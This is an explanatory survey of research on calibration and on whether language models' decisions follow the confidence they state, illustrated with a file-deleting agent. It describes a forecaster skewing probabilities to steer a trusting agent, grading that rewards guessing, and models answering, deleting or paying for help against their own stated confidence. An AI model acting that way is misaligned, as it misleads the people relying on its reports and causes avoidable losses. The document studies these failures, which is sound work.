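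In a 2007 correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler replaced some incorrectly simulated figures but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that a method for correcting estimates that works well for valuing the chosen option may not be the best one for making the choice.

An agent's estimates have to be right on average across the cases in which it makes a given choice. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) uses a form of decision calibration that requires this. Across all the rounds in which the agent performs a given act, the estimated value of every act must be unbiased, including the acts it rejected. The agent then has no swap regret, because if another act would have been better over those rounds, its estimated value would on average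 have been higher. This is less demanding than full calibration, since errors in forecasts of 0.992 and 0.998 can cancel out if both forecasts lead the agent to delete.

### Forecasting against an adversary

An agent's forecasts can affect what it is forecasting. Suppose an agent announces every evening the probability that the night's backup will run, and a saboteur reads the announcement. He stops the backup if the probability is above one half and lets it run otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least one half, so the ECE is at least 0.5. This strategy works against any deterministic forecaster, because someone who knows the method and the history can work out the next forecast.

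Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can counter the saboteur by randomising. The saboteur may know the method and the odds, but he must commit before he learns which forecast is drawn. Suppose the backup has run more than 60% of the time after forecasts of 0.60, and less than 61% of the time after forecasts of 0.61. The forecaster chooses between the two at random, with odds that balance the two accumulated errors. Whether or not the backup runs, the expected increase in one error then roughly offsets the expected decrease in the other. By repeating this on a fine enough grid of forecasts, the forecaster can become almost calibrated in the long run against any opponent.

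It can do this without knowing anything about backups, so good calibration over a long record is not by itself evidence of insight. The method fails if the saboteur can see the random number before he acts. Noarov and colleagues extend the approach by making forecasts unbiased conditional on the act each user chooses, so that a whole collection of users will have little swap regret even against an adversary. Other algorithms achieve low regret without forecasting probabilities.

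The forecaster may have different aims from the agent that relies on it. In *Persuasive Calibration* (2025), Feng and Tang work out how a forecaster could exploit a permitted amount of calibration error to influence an agent that trusts it. When the forecaster cares only about how the agent responds, it does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones and being accurate in between. If the company supplying the backup probabilities earned a fee for each deleted file, it could report 0.991 for files with a true rate of 0.985, triggering deletions that lose an average of 0.5 units each. An ECE limit of 0.001 would still let it do this for a sixth of all files.

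### Prediction sets for cautious agents

For agents that care more about guarantees than average results, a set of possible outcomes can be more useful than a probability. Conformal prediction produces such sets from almost any model. In its basic form, the designer takes some cases with known answers and scores how badly each true answer fits the model's prediction. She then chooses a cutoff so that a fraction 1 − α of the scores fall below it. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is below the cutoff. With a small adjustment for sample size, the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α however bad the model is, though a bad model produces large sets.

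In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue that these sets suit an agent that wants to maximise the utility it will reach with probability at least 1 − α, known in finance as value at risk. Such an agent should choose the act with the best worst case over the outcomes in its set. They prove that no policy serves this aim better than this one combined with well-designed sets. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds the sets around the user's utilities and guarantees the chosen level of safety with finite data. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it achieved higher utility than other conformal methods at every level of risk they tried.

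With α = 0.01, an agent that knew the true rates could use the set {backup} for a file with a 0.995 probability of having a backup. The worst case for deleting would then be +1, so the agent would delete the file. At 0.97, it would have to include "no backup" in the set, which would make the worst case −99, so it would hold. These choices agree with expected utility only because α happens to match the threshold. With α = 0.05, the agent would also use {backup} at 0.97 and delete the file. Like tail discounting, value at risk can make an agent reckless about rare disasters.

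The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. Suppose an agent produces sets for 1,000 files with α = 0.01, and only 100 of the sets are {backup}. The guarantee allows about ten errors in total, and all ten could be among the 100 files that the agent deletes. Only 90% of the deleted files would have a backup, and each deletion would lose 9 units on average.

### When conditions change

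Kiyani and colleagues assume that past and future cases come from the same fixed distribution. Most of the tests and corrections above rely on the same assumption. If the backup disk begins to fail after the operator has checked the agent's ratings, files that the agent still rates at 0.995 may have a backup only 97% of the time. The agent will keep expecting to gain half a unit per deletion while it loses an average of 2, and the earlier test will still appear to support its ratings.

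Methods designed for an adversary don't assume a stable world, so their guarantees still hold after such a change, but those guarantees concern the whole record. If an agent rates 10,000 files and the disk fails before the last 100, those last deletions lose 200 units in total, or 0.02 per file over the full record. The average can be that small even when a fault makes every new deletion a mistake. The method of Noarov and colleagues can also limit errors on parts of the record, such as files on a particular disk, but the designer has to specify the right parts in advance.

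All these online methods also need data on what happened. Zhao and colleagues note that a hospital may never find out how some of its patients fared. An agent that leaves a file alone doesn't learn whether there was a backup unless someone checks, and an agent that deletes the only copy may not find out until somebody needs the file. By then it may have deleted many other files because of the same rating.

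## What counts as a language model's confidence?

So far, we have taken the file-rating agent's ratings, such as 0.995 for a backup, as given. If the agent is a language model, somebody has to decide where to get that number. Researchers use four main sources, which can give very different numbers for the same answer.

### Four measures

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from that distribution. There are four common ways to get a measure of confidence:

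- Token probability: multiply the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, or take their geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. A variant asks whether a claim is true and reads off the probability of "True".
- Sample agreement: ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread.
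- Stated confidence: ask the model for a percentage.
- Probe: record the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes a text. Then use cases with known answers to fit a simple classifier that turns activations into a probability that the answer is correct.

Suppose a model reads some logs, writes a paragraph of reasoning that ends with "so a backup exists", and then answers "Yes". After that paragraph, it gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.999. When it repeats the whole task ten times, it answers "Yes" eight times. When asked for a percentage, it gives 95%. A probe gives 0.90. At the 0.99 threshold, an agent would delete the files only if it relied on the token probability.

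The 0.999 is so high because it measures how likely "Yes" is given the reasoning the model has already written, not whether that reasoning is right. Sample agreement does better here because the reasoning can vary between samples. But if the model misreads the logs in the same way every time, its samples will all agree, and ten samples are too few to distinguish 0.97 from 0.995.

### Do these numbers measure credences?

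Researchers often write that a language model is, say, 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what such statements mean, whether language models have credences, and whether current methods could reveal them.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean statements about a model's confidence literally. Researchers support these statements with measurements, which suggests they think there is a fact to discover. They also attribute confidence in all sorts of claims, not only claims about which token comes next, which counts against reading the statements as shorthand for next-token probabilities. Keeling and Street allow that some researchers may mean only a number that matches success rates, whatever produces it, and that would be enough for an engineer who wants to flag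 doubtful answers. But many who developed the methods wanted models to be honest about their internal states. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, for example, warned that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if the model's own confidence differs from the number it outputs.

Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have credences. They use "credences" to mean internal states that, together with utilities, cause behaviour, so a model wouldn't count as having them just because its choices satisfied Savage's axioms. The best argument that models have credences is that this would explain what they can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated space using text commands and then describe it. Probes can also predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. However, statistical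 patterns in language might explain the navigation, and the probes show only that the activations contain information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that a system whose desires happened to correlate with the truth would give the same result. Even if models have internal states that are like beliefs, those states may not come in degrees.

Keeling and Street's doubts about the methods apply even if models do have credences. A program draws the stated percentage at random from several that the model could have produced, so a single report may miss the credence by chance. Averaging many reports would help, but any method based on repeated samples depends on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution from which the program draws tokens. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2 at temperature 1, "Yes" gets 0.94 at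 temperature 0.5 and 0.67 at temperature 2. The user can therefore change how often the samples agree without changing what the model has learned. Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature, typically 1, and sampling from the full distribution, but they see no explanation of why the resulting frequencies should match the model's credences.

Token probabilities have a different problem as a measure of credence, because they apply to words rather than propositions. Suppose a model is asked whether Fincher directed the film and assigns 0.60 to "Yes", 0.10 to equivalents such as "sure", 0.10 to "No", 0.12 to "probably" and the remaining 0.08 to irrelevant words. Its credence could be 0.60, 0.70 if we include the equivalents, or 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 if we count only the words that affirm or deny the claim. That last figure ignores "probably", which also expresses a degree of confidence,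 and it's unclear how to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 70% chance of saying yes. Rewording the question can also change all these numbers.

This is a good argument against treating any one measure as the model's credence, but the measures can still be useful. A reading that varies at random can be informative, and an operator who applies the 0.99 threshold herself needs only a number that matches the frequency of backups. She needs the model's credence if she wants to predict what the model will do when it makes the decision.

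### How well the measures predict correctness

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Later studies disagreed about which measure was better, and newer work suggests this question was too simple.

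In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They used Tian and colleagues' prompt to get an answer and a stated probability. They then kept both fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. They used AUROC to measure how well each confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

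The token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. The average token probability for the same answers rose from 0.15 to 0.73. Its ECE was 0.31 in both cases, because the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and mostly too high after the original prompt. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.43. A similar shift appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Part of the earlier disagreement may therefore come from which prompt researchers used when measuring the token probability. Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate, and found that stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

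One measure of confidence can also be better calibrated than another but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three measures on 842 questions about facts and mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly. In the table, resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each level of confidence and the overall accuracy, so higher is better. For the ECE and the Brier score, lower is better.

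| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sample agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE because, after recalibration, it stayed close to the overall success rate. Always stating that rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.20. Sample agreement was less well calibrated but had twice the resolution, so it was the most useful of the three for deciding which answers to trust.

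The models' stated confidence also depended heavily on how Ghosh and colleagues asked for it. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and for a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the numerical format, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher.

The probe did better, but some of its success may come from features of the question. It was trained to predict whether the model's samples would disagree, not whether the answer was right. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a simple classifier based on the question's words. For questions about facts, this happened in 9 of 11 combinations.

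On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a probe trained to predict correctness was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites similar results, in which probes had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. It concludes that the models have useful information about their errors but fail to express it.

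If stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness, it may track something else. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether it just reports the token probabilities or reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. In work cited by *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, activations near the answer predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone, which supports the second view. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder barely predicted whether an answer was right, but still predicted whether the model would later stand by the answer or abstain.

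### What a probe detects

A probe can be very accurate without measuring the confidence an operator needs. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested this with 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They made versions with a planted error, such as a wrong unit or a number ten times too large, in an earlier step of the conversation. They trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether the context contained an error. They tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ran one of them with and without extended reasoning.

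The probes detected the planted errors with AUROCs above 0.98. They still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from their training data, so they had learned more than the signs of particular mistakes. The best measure based on token probabilities scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Without extended reasoning, the models never hedged in their answers.

But the same probes did no better than chance at predicting whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47–0.53). The test may have missed a weak signal, because the models' accuracy was only 23–31% without planted errors or extended reasoning, which left few correct answers for an error to spoil. Goel and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that models required to give a confidence score used only two values, and that the error rates at those values were indistinguishable.

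The results support a narrower claim than the title, which suggests that the models know they are wrong and don't say so. A probe can detect an error in the context from the model's activations, but this doesn't indicate whether the answer is wrong. Replacing the faulty step with a newly generated one reduced the probe's alarm rate from 96–100% to 32–39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. In the file example, a probe might reliably detect a garbled log line but not help decide whether the files have a backup.

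The probe worked better when it was used to choose among four versions of the next step, keeping the one that looked least like an error. On the largest Llama model, this corrected four answers and made no correct answers wrong. On the smallest Qwen model, it made one correct answer wrong, and its benefit depended on the kind of error.

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the leading commercial systems. But they show that an operator has to validate a measure on the model, task and prompt she will use.

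### Why grading rewards guessing

How a model expresses doubt also depends on its training. Language models first learn to predict text, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this tends to make their probabilities calibrated in a basic sense. If a model's probabilities for likely texts were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would improve its predictions, so training should remove the error. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 fit this account. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse afterwards.

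Calibration at this stage doesn't prevent false answers. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it would no longer match the distribution of the text it learned from.

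Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains on the other 40 scores 60, and the one that guesses scores 64 on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Giving a model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails.

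They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. The guessing model would average 60 + 4 − 36 = 28, and the model that abstains would still score 60. With t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points, which gives the same payoffs and the same threshold as deleting a file.

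How cautious a model should be depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so the target has to be stated. A stated target also lets testers check a model's confidence without asking for a number. They can vary the target, t, and see whether the model answers only when it is more than t likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want to add such targets to the main benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

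Kalai and colleagues show what the scores reward, but they don't train a model under the new scoring to find out how much of the guessing in today's models the current scores cause. Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't directly explain why models state such high percentages, since a stated percentage has no effect on the score. For the same reason, it doesn't reward accurate percentages.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

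*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes a model's stated confidence affect its reward in training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In this method, the model also states a confidence q, and the reward subtracts a Brier penalty, which makes it 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. When q is close to 1, the reward is therefore close to 1 if the answer is right and close to −1 if it is wrong.

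A reward for calibration alone could backfire, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The combined reward removes this incentive. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

With the Brier penalty, the expected reward is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model should give its best answer and state its true chance of being right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 10% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.23, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

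Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets, including ones on general knowledge, mathematics and science.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
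|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond text prediction | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With the ordinary reward, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The Brier term raised the AUROC to 0.69. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

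For the model with the ordinary reward, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36, because the model usually committed to an answer in its reasoning before writing it out. A probe on the same model had an AUROC of only 0.55 but an ECE of 0.10. The probe's ECE rose to 0.38 on the other datasets, so its calibration didn't carry over to new kinds of question.

Damani and colleagues had also asked their model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a percentage. Without the analysis, its ECE was 0.09. Adding the same analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Repeated analyses of the same answer usually led to similar percentages. This weakens Keeling and Street's objection that a stated confidence is a matter of chance, at least for models trained in this way.

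Their other worry remains, because the reward depends only on whether the percentage matches the success rate. A model could earn the reward by learning which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, even if the percentage doesn't reflect a state that guides its choices.

The trained model is also far from accurate enough for the file example. With an ECE of 0.03, an operator could lose up to 3 units per file, and with an ECE of 0.21, up to 21. On unfamiliar datasets, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right, with percentages adding up to more than 100%. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same Brier-score reward and also uses a model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

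## Do language models choose in line with the confidence they state?

Suppose a language model reports 95% confidence that some files have a backup and then deletes them, although the threshold for deleting them is 99%. Either the model acts on a different credence from the one it reports, or its choice does not take the threshold into account. Researchers can look for such mismatches using only the stated confidence, the choice and the payoffs, without knowing whether the stated confidence is accurate. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

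### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. The prompt stated λ, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the decision threshold, λ/(1 + λ), ranged from 0.09 to 0.99. The highest threshold is the same as for deleting a file.

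The questions came from three sets: school mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. On all three, the models rarely abstained, and higher penalties barely changed how often they did so or how confident they said they were. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models decide. The table gives results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Utility is scaled by the size of the penalty.

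| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit it | Utility, model's own choices | Utility, threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
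| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside threshold raised utility for all ten models, but they all still scored below 0, the utility of always abstaining. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often express their uncertainty accurately but don't act on it. The models did choose badly given their stated confidence. But the first part of the conclusion looks too generous for these questions, because the stated confidence was far too high, with an expected calibration error between 0.47 and 0.85.

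The seriousness of the contradictions varied by model. GPT-4.1-mini's choices went against its stated confidence 85% of the time, but in those cases its confidence was only about 0.07 from the threshold on average. For GPT-5-nano, the average gap was about 0.45. It would state roughly 50% confidence in an answer and then risk a loss at least ten times the possible gain.

### Accepting contracts at fixed stakes

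Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, judged how models choose more favourably. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write a piece of Python code. For each one, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it gained $1 for working code or lost $1 for code that failed, and it saw the result before the next offer. They ran 512 such series and picked the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Accepting every contract and declining every contract therefore both had an expected profit of zero, while a model that knew in advance which tasks it could do would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

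Every model was overconfident. After a run of contracts in which they could do only half the tasks, all of them still predicted success more than half the time. GPT 4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made roughly zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It was already somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks it could do, and it benefited from being more selective rather than from getting better at this.

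Barkan and colleagues then estimated a utility function for each model from its stated probabilities and its decisions. They found that all the models chose roughly as expected utility maximisers would if those probabilities were correct. This suggests that the models lost money because they misjudged their abilities.

A fitted utility function can rule out some patterns of choice, such as accepting contracts at a 0.6 probability of success and declining them at 0.9, but it can fit almost any cutoff. If a model accepted contracts only when its probability of success was above 0.8, the fit would imply that it gives a lost dollar four times the weight of a gained one. The experiment doesn't test whether the cutoff changes with the stakes. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated probability of success, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion.

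In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 500 software problems, allowed up to 70 tool calls on each, and asked for a new forecast of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start. An agent that acted rationally on such forecasts could become more willing to take risks late in a long task without better grounds for it.

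### Inferring the costs from the choices

A fitted utility function is more informative when researchers also test it against something else. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* with four kinds of medical case: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision.

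Yamin and colleagues inferred a model's penalties for errors and deferral from these choices. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.2 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it and 5p for ruling it out. The model should diagnose above 0.8, rule out below 0.04 and defer in between. These two thresholds are enough to recover the ratios of the three penalties. Real choices are noisier, so the researchers assumed that a model is more likely to choose an action the lower its expected penalty, and looked for the penalties that made its actual choices most probable.

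Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what costs it was using. The table shows how often a model's choices were the best ones given its stated probability and each set of costs. For the last column, they put the model's earlier probability into the prompt and estimated the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model described | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred, with its probability in the prompt |
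|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The inferred costs fit the models' choices better than the models' own descriptions do, so an operator can judge a model's caution better by watching its choices than by asking it. But the middle column may overstate how closely those choices follow the models' confidence. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero fits that behaviour well even if confidence played no part in it.

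When the prompt told a model which costs to use, the costs inferred from its choices usually moved in the right direction, though often too little or too far. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. When models were given a probability, they chose as if deferring had a higher cost. An operator who gives a model a better estimate may therefore make it less cautious.

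All this assumes that the stated probability is close to the one behind the choice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group on the same medical data, tests that assumption. If the stated probability reflects all the evidence behind the model's choice, then among cases given the same probability, the choice should not help predict the outcome. Suppose an agent gives many files a 0.97 probability of having a backup but deletes only some of them. If the deleted files turn out to have backups more often than the others, the agent's choices depend on evidence that its stated probability leaves out. Yamin and colleagues report that simply asking for the probability did well on such tests, and better than requests that also mentioned the consequences of errors.

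### Does confidence influence the choice?

A model's confidence could match its choices without influencing them, because both depend on something else, such as how hard a question looks. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and measured its confidence from its token probabilities, which they had calibrated on other questions. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

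Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence before giving it the option to abstain, so the option can't have influenced the confidence. GPT-4o then abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 0.77, and each extra 0.1 of confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or features of its wording did.

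To get causal evidence, they changed the activations of an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They first compared its activations on questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with its activations on questions where it only slightly preferred its answer. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model responded to 500 new questions. Without the intervention, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%.

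Something in those activations clearly affects whether the model abstains, but it is less clear that this something is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues selected the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the difference they added may partly encode a readiness to abstain. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but part of that shift is the change in the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the behaviour they want to explain. The first experiment avoids this weakness because they measured confidence separately, but it is only correlational.

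Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it acted as if the threshold were higher than stated. At 80% confidence, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The fitted curve implies that it would abstain about 30% of the time at a threshold of 20% and about 75% of the time at a threshold of 80%.

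Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, even after they accounted for the token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* similarly found that stated confidence is a better guide to whether a model will stand by an answer than to whether the answer is right.

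The link between stated confidence and behavior is weaker in conversation. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence that models give on isolated questions with their behavior in interactive settings, and concluded that the two don't align. When a user challenged their answers, the models were only moderately consistent in defending those they had been confident about, and some were much more consistent than others. Neither good task performance nor good calibration reliably predicted consistency.

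### Paying for help that cannot be worth it

Unusual utilities, or a gap between stated and real confidence, could explain most of the bad choices described so far. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that rules out both explanations. A model could answer a multiple-choice question itself or consult an expert. A right answer from either source earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, but consulting the expert also lost the model a fixed number of points, plus a further deduction for waiting. The model should therefore consult only when the expert's accuracy, minus the total deduction, is higher than its own chance of being right.

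The largest penalty for waiting was 1.5 points. At that penalty, consulting the expert scored at most −0.5, even when the expert was correct, while a model that answered alone scored 0 even when it was wrong. Seven open models still consulted the expert, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Risk aversion can't justify this, since the worst result of answering alone is better than the best result of consulting. Expected utility, Buchak's rule and the rules for imprecise credences all forbid it.

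All seven models consulted the expert more often when they were less confident, but they responded much less to the expert's stated accuracy. When help was free and that accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, consultation should have increased by 42 to 72 percentage points. Instead, the changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6. Introducing a charge of 0.1 points made four of the models consult more, by 12 to 14 percentage points. Mentioning that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no charge, increased consultation in five of the seven.

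You and colleagues checked whether the models could handle the numbers. All seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But they chose the action with the higher expected score on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials when given the two accuracies and the charge. Always answering or always consulting would have been right on 50%. When the prompt stated both expected scores, the models chose correctly on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials. Adding such scores to real questions was less helpful, because a table of scores lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in tests on three of the models.

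These seven models had at most 32 billion parameters. You and colleagues turned off their reasoning and read each decision from the first token. In a wider comparison of 46 models from nine developers, 28 clearly consulted on more than 5% of questions at the highest charge, and 16 consulted on more than half.

### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in who decides how much an error matters, and in when the model gives its confidence.

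| Study | Stakes | When researchers measured confidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Stated, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 | Alongside the decision | Abstention hardly responds to the penalty |
| Barkan and colleagues | Fixed at $1 either way | Before the task, alongside the decision | Choices fit an estimated utility function |
| Yamin and colleagues, on diagnosis | Inferred from choices | In a separate conversation | Choices fit the inferred costs 61% to 82% of the time |
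| Kumaran and colleagues | Left open, then a stated threshold | Before abstaining was an option | Abstention follows confidence, with a shifted threshold |
| You and colleagues | Stated, in 54 combinations | In a separate prompt | Consultation follows confidence but not the charges |

The main disagreement, between Wang and colleagues and Barkan and colleagues, is largely due to differences in what their experiments could detect. A model that acts whenever its confidence is above 0.5, whatever the stakes, would look perfectly rational in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, which offered contracts for $1 either way. It would also do well in Wang and colleagues' experiment at a penalty of 1, where the correct threshold is also 0.5. At a penalty of 99, the correct threshold is 0.99, so the model would choose wrongly whenever its confidence was between 0.5 and 0.99. Wang and colleagues did find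 that choices mostly fitted stated confidence at penalties of 5 or less. Both groups' results are therefore consistent with models that act on their confidence but don't adjust their threshold to the stakes.

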